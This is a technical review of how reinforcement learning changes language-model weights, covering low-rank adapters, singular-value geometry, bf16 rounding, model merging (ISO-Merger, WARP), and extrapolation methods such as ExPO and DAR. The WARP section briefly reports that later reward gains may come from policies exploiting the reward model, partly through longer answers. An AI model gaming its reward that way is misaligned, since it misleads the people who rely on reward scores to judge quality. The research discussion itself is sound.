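| Model | Before RL | About 200 trained weights | About 100,000 trained weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

Training about 200 weights recovered 87% of the full gain in the 7B instruct model but only 29% in the maths model, which had more to gain. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained weights as Qwen models to do equally well. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would leave less for RL to add.

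### Where low-rank training falls short

*GeoRA* reports that ordinary LoRA does not match full training, even at rank 16. It proposes a variant that starts from a masked copy of each pretrained matrix, keeping mainly the small weights. The 16 leading directions of this copy become the initial adapter, and the method subtracts them from the frozen weights so that the model is unchanged when training begins. Because the adapter starts at a nonzero value, the resulting update can have a rank of up to 32. The scores below are averages over four maths benchmarks:

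| Model | Before RL | Full training | LoRA | GeoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.5 | 33.8 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5 | 24.4 | 21.7 | 24.5 |

LoRA achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full training in both models, and PiSSA, a LoRA variant aimed at the principal directions, scored between the two. GeoRA, which is also low-rank, matched full training, so low rank itself didn't cause LoRA's shortfall.

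The LoRA result still conflicts with that of Thinking Machines, who also trained Qwen3-8B on the DeepMath problems. The learning rate may explain the difference. Thinking Machines tuned it separately for each method and found that LoRA works best at about ten times the best rate for full training, so LoRA would perform worse than it can if run at a rate suited to full training.

Raising the rank can also hurt performance. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), LoRA on Qwen3-8B performed about equally well across most ranks from 1 to 64, then collapsed at 128 and 256. Effective rank doesn't explain the collapse, because the failed rank-256 update had a higher effective rank than the working rank-64 one. The number of trained weights is also a poor guide to how many directions an update uses. Full training produced an update with a markedly lower effective rank than DoRA and QuanTA, two other adapters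 that trained under 0.6% of the weights.

Discarding weak directions during training can also hurt accuracy. *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents an optimizer that adjusts the rank of each update to the spectrum of the gradient. At two model scales, average accuracy was 22.3 and 34.6 with a hard energy cutoff, and 27.2 and 38.5 with a rule that changed the rank smoothly.

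### What "low-rank delta" can mean

Training can apparently reach similar behaviour through different low-rank changes. Ye and colleagues trained a rank-one LoRA and compared it with the leading direction of the update from full RL training. The two had an overall similarity close to zero, although their output directions were better aligned than their input directions.

The phrase "low-rank delta" therefore accurately describes a LoRA update. For full RL training, it is defensible only as shorthand for the claim that a low-rank update could have achieved the same result.

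The evidence for even that claim comes mostly from maths problems with checkable answers. If the capacity argument is right, the claim should also hold for RLHF with a learned reward, since a reward with 256 distinguishable levels would supply at most 8 bits of information per answer. But none of these LoRA experiments used a reward learned from human preferences, the kind WARP uses.

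## Where the updates lie relative to the pretrained weight structure

RL barely changes the singular values of a model's weight matrices or rotates their leading directions. Zhu and colleagues took this as evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights steers RL away from those directions. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors, found that a random update of the same size would change the singular values about as little. Later experiments support a weaker claim, that training along the leading directions is risky but can work.

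### Directions and scaling factors

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The columns of V are the input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ holds the singular values, largest first. The principal directions are the ones with the largest singular values.

An update can change a matrix's singular values, rotate its singular directions, or do both. Take the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose singular directions are the coordinate axes. Adding 0.1 to the top-left entry raises the first singular value from 2 to 2.1 without rotating the directions. Adding 0.1 to the top-right entry instead rotates the input directions by 3.8° and the output directions by 1.9°, but changes the singular values by only about 0.003 and 0.002.

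The same split applies to any matrix if the update Δ is written in the matrix's own singular directions, as UᵀΔV. For small updates, the diagonal entries change the singular values and the off-diagonal entries rotate the singular directions.

### The geometry claim

Zhu and colleagues call their account the three-gate theory. The first gate is the KL limit on each training step. The second is the model's geometry, which they argue steers RL away from the principal directions and toward directions of low curvature, where weight changes have little effect on the model's outputs. The third is bf16 rounding, which hides small changes.

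They tested this on released models: a Qwen3-8B model trained with SFT and then RLVR, the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model, and two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar maths scores, one trained with SFT and the other with RL. RL barely rotated the leading directions and left the singular values almost unchanged. SFT changed both much more.

Six models trained with RL as agents, for tasks such as web research and software engineering, showed the same pattern as the other RL models. Two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, also showed it. They are the paper's closest examples to RLHF, though neither method uses a separate reward model. SimPO also has no reference policy, so a stable spectrum doesn't require a KL penalty.

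The theoretical argument for the second gate uses two standard bounds:

change in any singular value ≤ ‖Δ‖₂

sin(rotation of the top k directions) ≤ ‖Δ‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

Here ‖Δ‖₂ is the largest singular value of the update. Neither bound depends on the update's direction, so both predict a stable spectrum for any sufficiently small update, with or without steering.

The bounds also predict much of the contrast with SFT. Suppose a random update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 0.1% of the matrix's norm, as is common in RL. The update's largest singular value is then about 0.2% of a typical singular value of the matrix. If the gap in the second bound is 10% of a typical singular value, the leading directions can rotate by at most about 1°. An update with 15% of the matrix's norm, like the one from Olmo 3's SFT stage, makes the right-hand side of the second bound greater than one, so the bound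 doesn't limit the rotation.

### How stable a random update would be

*ISO* compares the change in the singular values with the norm of the whole update. On average, the ratio was about 2% for an RL stage, again ProRL, and 32% for the SFT stage before it. Pooling all of ProRL's matrices gives 3%. This agrees with Shiromani's measurement that ProRL moved the weights by 0.32% of their norm, since 3% of that is about 0.01%, the change in singular values that *ISO* reports.

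A ratio of 2% looks like strong evidence that RL preserves the spectrum, but a random update would give nearly the same figure. In singular directions, an n × n update has n² entries, and only the n on the diagonal change the singular values. A random update spreads its energy evenly, so the diagonal gets

n / n² = 1/n

of the energy. The corresponding share of the norm is the square root of this. Many matrices in the 1.5-billion-weight model have n = 1,536, which gives 1/√1,536, or 2.6%. For a rectangular matrix, n is the length of the longer side, so the share is smaller still.

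*ISO* corrects for this by dividing the energy on the diagonal by the energy expected there from a random update. If a steering effect protected the spectrum, this ratio would be much smaller than one.

| Comparison | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, SFT followed by RL | 1.02–1.35 | 89–1,364 |
| Two 14B models trained from the same base | 1.4–3.2 | 117–4,810 |

The ranges cover the averages for different types of weight matrix. RL puts slightly more of its update into the singular values than expected by chance, so this measure doesn't suggest that RL protects the spectrum. *ISO* draws the same conclusion and no longer treats the stable spectrum as evidence of a preference.

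Size alone can't explain the SFT figures, but shrinkage might. Multiplying a whole matrix by 0.97 changes only its singular values, and *ISO* reports that the SFT stage of the 1.5B model contracted the spectrum. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight toward zero at each step, has this effect. If weight decay is the cause, the contrast between SFT and RL partly reflects the optimizer settings.

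SFT doesn't always distort the spectrum either. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) and *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) both found that the singular values of the attention matrices hardly changed after SFT or RL, while the singular vectors rotated. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, JustRL changed the singular values more than SFT did, which is the opposite of the usual result.

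### Which individual weights change

The geometry claim also covers which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from the same 1.5B checkpoint with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they computed the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights whose stored values changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.58 in the query matrix of the 13th block, compared with the 0.43 expected if each run had changed weights at random. The other six matrices in the block gave similar results.

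Rounding could produce most of this excess, as it could for the overlaps that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. A chance level of 0.43 means each run changed about 60% of the weights, and the earlier rounding calculation gives an expected overlap of about 0.55 in that case.

The changed weights also form stripes, along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the attention output matrix. In one run, the stripes were visible by step 240 and stayed in the same positions through step 1,200. Rounding could still explain them if those rows and columns contain smaller weights.

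Zhu and colleagues tested whether RL avoids important weights. They rebuilt each matrix from only its leading singular directions and labeled the largest entries of the rebuilt copy "principal weights". RL changed these less often than expected by chance, and low-magnitude weights more often. But weights that are large in the copy also tend to be large in the original, and bf16 rounding hides more of the changes to large weights.

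The paper tries to separate the two effects by excluding principal weights that also have low magnitude, but this makes the problem worse. The overlap with RL's changes falls further, as rounding alone would predict, because the remaining principal weights are larger and changes to them are less visible. A fairer test would compare principal and non-principal weights of the same magnitude, using float32 values.

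### The scrambling test

Zhu and colleagues call one experiment causal evidence that pretrained geometry steers RL. They rotated the space between the value and output matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and also reordered the attention heads in one of those layers, without changing what either layer computes. They then ran RL on the modified model and compared the positions of the weights that changed with those from a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance in the two modified layers but stayed high in the untouched layers.

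The result rules out the idea that RL favours fixed positions in a matrix regardless of what is stored there. It is weaker evidence about singular directions, because both operations multiply the matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which leaves every singular value unchanged and transforms the singular directions along with the matrix. The scrambled layer therefore keeps its spectrum and its function, and only the individual weights are moved or mixed.

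Adam and bf16 rounding both act on individual weights, so either could make the changed positions depend on the weights' values. Reordering the heads would lower the overlap even if RL updated the same heads, because the comparison uses their original positions.

### Training along the principal directions

If RL avoids the principal weights for a reason, forcing it to train them should hurt. The experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained only preselected weights of a 1.5B model tests this, because one of the sets was the principal weights. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks:

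| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Low-magnitude | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the principal half gave the worst result at both points, about 1.5 points below the other half. In that run, the policy also moved away from its starting point most slowly in KL. This fits the theory, but rounding could also explain it, because rounding hides more of the changes to large weights. The experiment has no run that trains a random 50% of the weights, which would show whether the principal half is unusually bad or the other half unusually good.

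PiSSA offers a different test. Like LoRA, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, but it starts them from the r leading singular directions:

B = UᵣΣᵣ^½ and A = Σᵣ^½Vᵣᵀ

Like GeoRA, PiSSA subtracts the product of its initial adapter matrices from the frozen weights. PiSSA often beats LoRA in SFT, and the Thinking Machines report suggested that it might also help in RL. Zhu and colleagues tested it in RL at three ranks and three learning rates. It gave no clear gain over LoRA and often collapsed early at the higher learning rates. They concluded that the principal directions are poorly suited to RL.

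*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the collapse, but its result for MiLoRA counts against this explanation. MiLoRA starts from the *weakest* singular directions, so it should suit RL well if the explanation is right. It scored 18.0, against 42.5 for LoRA and 40.5 for the model before any RL.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, offer a better explanation. The lead author of *The Path Not Taken* is among them. They argue that much of the damage comes from the factors Σᵣ^½, which make training steps larger. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, a plain gradient step changes the product BA by approximately

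−(learning rate) × (G AᵀA + BBᵀG)

For PiSSA, AᵀA equals VᵣΣᵣVᵣᵀ, so the step along each principal direction is multiplied by that direction's singular value, which is often well above one. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried two variants without this scaling. Both start with B at zero and take A from the singular input directions, with LoRA-RLPO using the principal directions and LoRA-RLMO using the weakest.

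| Method | Starting directions | Scaled by singular values? | Average in Yin and colleagues | Average in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Random | No | 42.5 | 62.4 |
| PiSSA | Principal | Yes | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| MiLoRA | Weakest | Yes | 18.0 | 51.7 |
| LoRA-RLPO | Principal | No | – | 65.0 |
| LoRA-RLMO | Weakest | No | – | 63.8 |

The two papers used different benchmarks, so only scores in the same column are comparable. LoRA-RLPO kept its input directions close to the principal ones throughout training and still had the highest average score. LoRA-RLPO clearly didn't collapse, though its lead over LoRA is within the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning in the principal directions is "not inherently harmful" but "considerably more fragile".

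It is still unclear why removing the scaling also stabilized training in the weakest directions, where small singular values should already shrink the steps. PiSSA also doesn't always collapse. It scored above LoRA in *GeoRA*'s experiments, so the outcome probably depends heavily on the learning rate.

### Sensitivity at equal size

The most direct evidence that principal directions matter comes from an experiment that holds the size of the update fixed. In *GCPO*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a single GRPO update from step 150 of a Qwen3-8B run on tool use. They strengthened or weakened the part that overlaps the principal directions, then rescaled the update in every layer to its original norm. Removing the overlapping part raised accuracy above the original 56.9%, and strengthening it steadily lowered accuracy. Adding a component in randomly chosen directions lowered accuracy much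 less.

They also tracked the overlap step by step. On average, 93.8% of the update's energy in Qwen3-8B lay outside the principal directions on both the input and output sides. Whether that shows avoidance depends on how many directions count as principal. For k directions on each side of an n × n matrix, a random update would put

1 − (1 − k/n)²

of its energy in the overlap. With n = 4,096, this is 0.4% for k = 8 and 6.2% for k = 128. The measured 6.2% would therefore be far above chance in the first case and exactly at chance in the second.

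However, the overlap rose in bursts, and in the runs that Yang and colleagues show, repeated bursts came before a fall in validation accuracy. Their method, GCPO, prevents these bursts by allowing only updates perpendicular to the eight leading directions on each side. It beat the best competing method by 1.0 to 2.4 points in all six combinations of model and task, and also beat ordinary LoRA of the same rank. So RL can work without updates along the leading directions, and may be safer without them.

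This sensitivity doesn't mean that RL updates favour low-curvature directions overall, since Shiromani's curvature measurements suggest the opposite. A direction outside the principal ones can still affect the outputs strongly, so principal weights are a poor substitute for measured curvature.

Some of the reported separation between SFT and RL updates in weight space comes from running RL after SFT. *GRRR* (2026) compares how the two rotate the singular directions of the pretrained weights. When RL follows SFT, its rotations are nearly perpendicular to those from SFT. When SFT and RL start separately from the same base model, their rotations are substantially more aligned.

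The observations in *The Path Not Taken* are mostly correct. RL usually leaves the spectrum and the leading directions nearly intact, and different runs change many of the same weights. The proposed cause needs revising, because small updates account for the stable spectrum and rounding accounts for much of the overlap between runs. The advice against PiSSA at high learning rates is still sound, but the problems there are at least partly due to the singular-value scaling.

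### Keeping the old spectrum

*ISO* also tests whether the small changes in the singular values matter, by restoring the ProRL model's pre-RL singular values while keeping its new directions. The model retained most of its gains. Combining the new singular values with the old directions brought no comparable improvement. This is to be expected when the changes in the singular values account for about 3% of the update's norm, or 0.1% of its energy.

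A further experiment asked whether the old directions could be kept instead. It used a model that had been through two stages of RL, first for spatial reasoning and then for controlling a robot. The authors kept the leading 90% of the directions in each matrix and looked for the closest match to the trained weights under different restrictions:

| What stays fixed | Median share of the update's norm left unexplained |
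|---|---|
| Input and output subspaces | 87% |
| Output subspace only | 45% |
| Input subspace only | 42% |
| Singular values only | 1.8% |

RL therefore changes the directions on both sides of a matrix. But these figures need the same correction for chance as the earlier ones, and *ISO* doesn't provide it. In a square matrix, keeping 90% of the directions on each side covers 81% of the possible entries. If we ignore complications at the cutoff, a random update would have 19% of its energy, or 44% of its norm, outside that 81%. The share would be larger for long, thin matrices. The figures are therefore high partly because of how many dimensions the cutoff excludes.

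*ISO* also trains models with the singular values frozen, applying Adam to the directions instead of the individual weights. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this averaged 47.0 on five maths benchmarks, against 44.8 for the best ordinary AdamW run. The gain doesn't seem to come from freezing the singular values. In a smaller model, accuracy was almost the same when they could also change (29.6 against 29.4), and Pion, another optimizer that preserves them, did worse than well-tuned AdamW.

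### Merging specialists by their rotations

ISO-Merger uses the same idea to combine several RL models trained from one checkpoint. For each weight matrix, it computes how RL rotated each model's input and output directions, and discards the rotations of the weakest 10%. It then adds the rotations, scaled so that each model's change keeps its full strength despite overlap with the others. Finally, it makes the resulting directions perpendicular again and rebuilds the matrix with the original singular values. The method needs no data or further training.

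It was compared with methods that work on the updates directly. Task arithmetic adds the scaled updates. TIES first drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts, and RAM averages each weight only over the specialists that changed it.

| Starting checkpoint and specialists | Best specialist | Task arithmetic | TIES | RAM | ISO-Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: coding, tool use, long-context memory | 60.8 | 61.9 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 63.8 |
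| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: coding, maths | 41.2 | 41.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 44.4 |

ISO-Merger had the highest average in both cases, by about one point. Restoring the original spectrum after a TIES merge lowered the 1.5B score from 43.5 to 43.1, so that step doesn't explain ISO-Merger's lead. Discarding the weakest rotations mattered most. Without that step, ISO-Merger scored 42.0.

Even plain addition produced a model that scored higher on average than any single specialist. For small rotations, adding weights and rotating directions have nearly the same effect. Halfway along the straight line between a matrix and a copy rotated by 1° in one plane, the singular values in that plane are 0.004% smaller than at either end. With a rotation of 60°, they would be 13% smaller. So when RL rotates the directions only slightly, averaging the weights leaves the singular values almost intact without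 any special method.

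## Interpolating back toward the starting weights: WARP and related methods

WARP, a method from Google DeepMind, trains several policies with RL, merges their updates and then interpolates the result back toward the starting weights. With Gemma 7B, it earned more reward than ordinary RL at the same KL divergence. Interpolating a single run back toward its start gave a much smaller gain, so much of the benefit came from merging separate runs.

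### Earlier weight averaging

Weight averaging had already reduced a similar side effect of training in image classification. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, can label photographs without training on the labels. It scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and averaged 73.3% on five variants that include sketches and paintings. Training a final layer on ImageNet raised its ImageNet score to 85.4% but lowered its average on the variants to 71.8%. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, interpolated between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Their method, WiSE-FT, scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher than earlier methods on the variants and 1.6 points higher on ImageNet. Averaging the two sets of weights equally was close to the best choice across a range of experiments.

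Averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, but not when it changes every layer. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks typically gives a model no better than an untrained one. Wortsman and colleagues found, however, that models stayed accurate along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights. They connected this to linear mode connectivity, the finding that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can often be interpolated this way, but did not establish why it occurs.

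Lin, Lin and colleagues (*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, 2023) applied the same idea to language models. The "alignment tax" is the loss of older abilities during RLHF. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations. For RLHF, they repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

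Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than nearly all the alternatives. Early stopping, limiting the update's rank with LoRA, and directly penalizing the weights' distance from their starting values all did worse. Replaying pretraining data also did worse on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much replayed data as RLHF data.

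Lin and colleagues also split the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging the earliest layers improved both the reward and the older abilities. They suggest that early layers hold features many tasks can use, such as representations of words, so averaging them combines a more varied set of features. They then chose a separate ratio for each group to maximize the reward while keeping the average ratio fixed, which beat using one ratio throughout. Splitting the model into six or nine groups worked slightly less well, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

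They recommend an average ratio of 0.2. By their formula, this keeps only 20% of the RLHF update, yet they report no loss of alignment. On Zephyr 7B, the blend raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. A model so close to its starting point would more likely lose most of its gains, so 0.2 may instead be the starting weights' share of the blend.

### How WARP works

Earlier methods averaged weights once, after training. WARP uses averaging at three points in a loop that can run several times.

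Each iteration begins with two or more RL runs from the same starting checkpoint, which is the SFT model in the first iteration. The runs see the same prompts in different orders. Each uses REINFORCE to maximize

r(y) − β × ln[ π(y) / π_anchor(y) ]

The anchor begins as a copy of the starting checkpoint and moves after every training step:

anchor ← (1 − μ) × anchor + μ × policy

With μ = 0.01, the anchor is an exponential moving average that trails the policy by about 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, the starting weights make up only 0.99^1,000, or 0.004%, of the anchor. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves, but doesn't stop it from eventually going far from the SFT model.

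The second stage merges the runs by spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the updates from two runs and Ω is the angle between them, then

merged = start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] × δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] × δ₂

WARP applies this formula to each layer separately, usually with λ = 0.5 so that both runs count equally.

The third stage, linear interpolation toward the initialization (LITI), keeps a fraction η of the merged update. The interpolated model at η = 0.3 becomes the starting checkpoint for the next iteration. Ramé and colleagues compare this outer loop to an optimizer in which the merged update serves as the gradient and η as the learning rate. After the last iteration, varying η from 0 to 1 produces models ranging from the SFT model to the one with the highest reward.

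### The geometry of merging

Across Gemma's 28 layers, the updates from two RL runs were typically close to perpendicular. This affects the length of their average. If both updates have norm l, the norm of their weighted average is

l × √(1 − 2(1 − cos Ω)(λ − λ²))

Averaging two perpendicular updates, each of length l, gives an update of length 0.71l, and averaging five gives one of length 0.45l. Plain averaging therefore already moves the merged model toward the starting checkpoint.

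SLERP restores the lost length. When the two updates are at a right angle, it multiplies each by 0.71 instead of 0.5, so their sum has norm l again. In general, an equal SLERP merge of two updates is their plain average divided by cos(Ω/2), which at a right angle makes the average 1.41 times as long.

If the angle were exactly 90° in every layer, applying LITI to the plain average and to the SLERP merge would trace the same line. Using η = 0.3 on the SLERP merge would match using η = 0.42 on the plain average. Ramé and colleagues checked this by extending both lines to η = 2. The two methods did about equally well at low KL, but SLERP did better at high KL. Since SLERP only rescales the average within each layer, the difference must come from angles that vary between layers, or from noise in the evaluation. SLERP's more practical advantage is that a given η keeps the same share of the full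 length however many runs are merged.

SLERP merges two models at a time, so WARP adds further runs one by one, using λ = 1/M for the Mth run. The WARP paper calls this extension "certainly suboptimal". With five perpendicular updates of equal length, it multiplies the first two by 0.54 and the last by 0.31, whereas equal treatment would multiply each by 0.45. In practice, the order in which runs were added made little difference to the results.

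SLERP has to use the angle between the two trained models' updates, because their full weights are almost identical. The angle between the full weights is close to zero, so applying SLERP to them gave nearly the same results as plain averaging.

### Why separate runs are nearly perpendicular

Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) found angles of 40–80° between updates. Ramé and colleagues suspect that RL runs diverge more because each policy learns from its own answers, while policies in SFT runs all learn from the same answers.

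Noise could also explain the difference. Two independent random vectors with millions of entries are almost exactly perpendicular, and RL updates grow in length much like a random walk. If a component shared by all runs made up 5% of each update's squared length, and the rest were specific to each run, the angle between two runs' updates would be 87°.

This would also explain what merging does. Averaging two runs keeps the shared component at full strength but shrinks the run-specific component to 0.71 of its norm. SLERP then multiplies both by 1.38, which returns the run-specific component to about its original size and makes the shared component 38% stronger. With five runs, the shared component would be about twice as strong as in a single run.

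In the Gemma experiments, SLERP raised the reward above that of either run and slightly increased the KL divergence, while plain averaging mainly lowered the divergence. We would expect this if the shared component produces most of the reward. The drop in KL from plain averaging also suggests that the run-specific part affects the model's answers. The experiments didn't separate the two parts, so this explanation is a conjecture.

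Mukherjee and colleagues found that separate runs change many of the same weights. The updates can still be nearly perpendicular, because the angle between them depends on the signs of the changes as well as their positions. Suppose one run changes four weights by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and another changes the same four by +1, −1, +1 and −1. The overlap is complete, but the products of the changes sum to zero, so the updates are perpendicular. Rounding would produce this pattern, because it makes small weights more likely to change in every run, whichever way they move.

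### Results on Gemma 7B

Ramé and colleagues trained Gemma on conversation prompts with a learning rate of 0.000001, a batch size of 128 and β = 0.1. By default, they merged two runs of 9,000 steps each.

Even without merging, runs with a moving anchor had a higher KL-reward frontier (the best reward reachable at each KL distance from the SFT model) than runs with a fixed anchor, although a fixed anchor with β = 0.01 did as well at low KL. A slower-moving anchor or a stronger KL penalty improved the frontier slightly but slowed training.

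They then merged two runs and applied LITI with several values of η. As η rose, the KL divergence grew almost linearly, while the reward rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Every resulting frontier was above the paths that the individual runs had followed during training. Training for longer and interpolating back therefore gave a better model at moderate KL than stopping early. Longer runs gave better models even at low KL, as long as η was smaller. Merging more runs, up to five, also improved the frontier.

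With only one run, however, LITI improved the reward much less. Averaging four checkpoints from that run, taken between steps 6,000 and 9,000, before applying LITI didn't help. The WARP paper concludes that the merged weights need to come from independent runs to be varied enough. WARP's frontier therefore can't show how well interpolation toward the starting weights works by itself.

The frontier improved with each of the full procedure's five iterations, though by less in the later ones. Starting the second iteration from η = 0.5 instead of 0.3 gave better results at high KL but worse results below about 65 nats. Interpolating toward the original SFT model instead of the current iteration's starting checkpoint made little difference.

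Comparisons of the models' answers showed less progress. In the table below, a preference for one answer counts for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points, depending on its strength, and a tie counts for zero. Positive averages favour the Gemma model.

| Gemma 7B model | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 release | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One RL run with a moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
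| WARP, iteration 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, iteration 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, iteration 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The scores stopped improving after the third iteration even though the KL-reward frontier kept rising, so the later gains in reward may have come partly from exploiting the reward model. Answer length is also evidence of this, since reward models often favour long answers, and the policy from the third iteration wrote longer answers than the one from the first at the same KL divergence. Subtracting 0.0005 × length from the reward made answers much shorter. Merging a policy trained with this penalty and one trained without it reduced the length bias and improved the frontier.

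WARP trained its policies with the largest reward model available, so there was no stronger model to judge them. Its frontiers therefore measure reward with the same model that the policies were trained to satisfy. An independent reward model would have been a better check.

They also compared the third iteration with the Gemma 1.1 release on standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP |
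|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP (coding) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |

These gains show that WARP can produce a strong model, but they don't isolate the effect of weight averaging. Gemma 1.1 was a separate release, and the table has no scores for WARP's own SFT starting point or for a single RL run.

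WARP also needs much more training. Its first three iterations each used two runs, which lasted 9,000 steps each in the first iteration and 7,000 each in the second and third. That makes 46,000 steps, about five times as many as one ordinary run. All five iterations took 66,000 steps. The runs within an iteration can proceed in parallel, and the final model takes no more compute to use than any other Gemma 7B.

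### Extrapolating past the trained model

Once interpolation works, one can also try η above 1. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, call this method ExPO:

extrapolated = trained + α × (trained − start)

This is the usual interpolation formula with η = 1 + α. They tried α from 0.1 to 0.5 on twelve open models trained with DPO or RLHF and used a separate reward model to choose the best value for each model.

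All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with its own. The largest gain was 10.1 points, for InternLM2-20B. After correcting for the judge's preference for long answers, that gain shrank to 2.4 points, and the largest corrected gain was 4.5 points, for Tulu 2 70B. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation can amplify a bias toward length along with real improvements. Scores on a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose slightly overall.

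Their explanation is a first-order approximation. If alignment quality is a smooth function Q of the weights, then

Q(trained + α × update) ≈ Q(trained) + α × (slope of Q along the update)

Extrapolating past the trained model helps if quality is still rising at that point. This could happen when a KL penalty or a short training run stops the policy too early. Zheng and colleagues say that the KL penalty keeps the weight update small enough for the approximation to work. That assumption is weak, because a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small weight update.

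They tested undertraining more directly by training a Zephyr SFT model on different amounts of preference data. Before this training, the model had a length-corrected win rate of 8.7%.

| Share of the data used for DPO | Win rate after DPO | Win rate after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

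After extrapolation, the model trained on 20% of the data beat the fully trained model, even when the fully trained model was extrapolated too. But the model trained on 40% improved by only 2 points, so the gain depends on the direction of the update as well as on undertraining.

ExPO and WARP don't contradict each other, because they have different goals. ExPO is meant to improve quality and doesn't control KL divergence, while WARP's LITI step gives up some reward to reduce KL divergence. WARP also extrapolates in one sense, because its SLERP step lengthens the plain average of two runs' weight changes by a factor of about 1.41 before LITI shortens it again.

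### Interpolating the reference policy

A 2026 method called DAR interpolates between policies instead of weights. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, start from the problem that RLHF with PPO restricts the policy in two ways. A KL penalty ties it to the initial policy π₀, while clipping keeps each update close to the current policy π_t. As π_t moves away from π₀, fewer policies are close to both. He and colleagues replace these restrictions with a weighted pair of KL penalties:

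average advantage − β × [ α × KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) × KL(π ‖ π_t) ]

The weights α and 1 − α sum to one, so the logarithms combine, and the bracket equals

KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ln C, where π_ref(y) = π₀(y)^α × π_t(y)^(1−α) / C

and C makes the probabilities sum to one. Two penalties therefore act as a single penalty toward an intermediate policy. With the earlier two-answer policies, which gave answer A 50% and 90%, α = 0.5 gives it 75%, the same as the halfway blend of weights when log-odds change linearly.

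The best policy for this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y)^α × π_t(y)^(1−α) × exp(A(y)/β) / Z

where A(y) is the advantage and Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. DAR samples answers from π_t and fits the model to π* by supervised learning, giving each answer the weight (π₀(y)/π_t(y))^α × exp(A(y)/β).

Repeating this exactly, with a fixed reward, would lead to

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/(αβ))

This is the ordinary RLHF optimum with a penalty of αβ. The second KL term slows convergence, but the first still determines the endpoint. WARP's moving anchor gives training no comparable endpoint, because the anchor eventually follows the policy however far it moves. The number of training steps and η have to limit the KL divergence instead.

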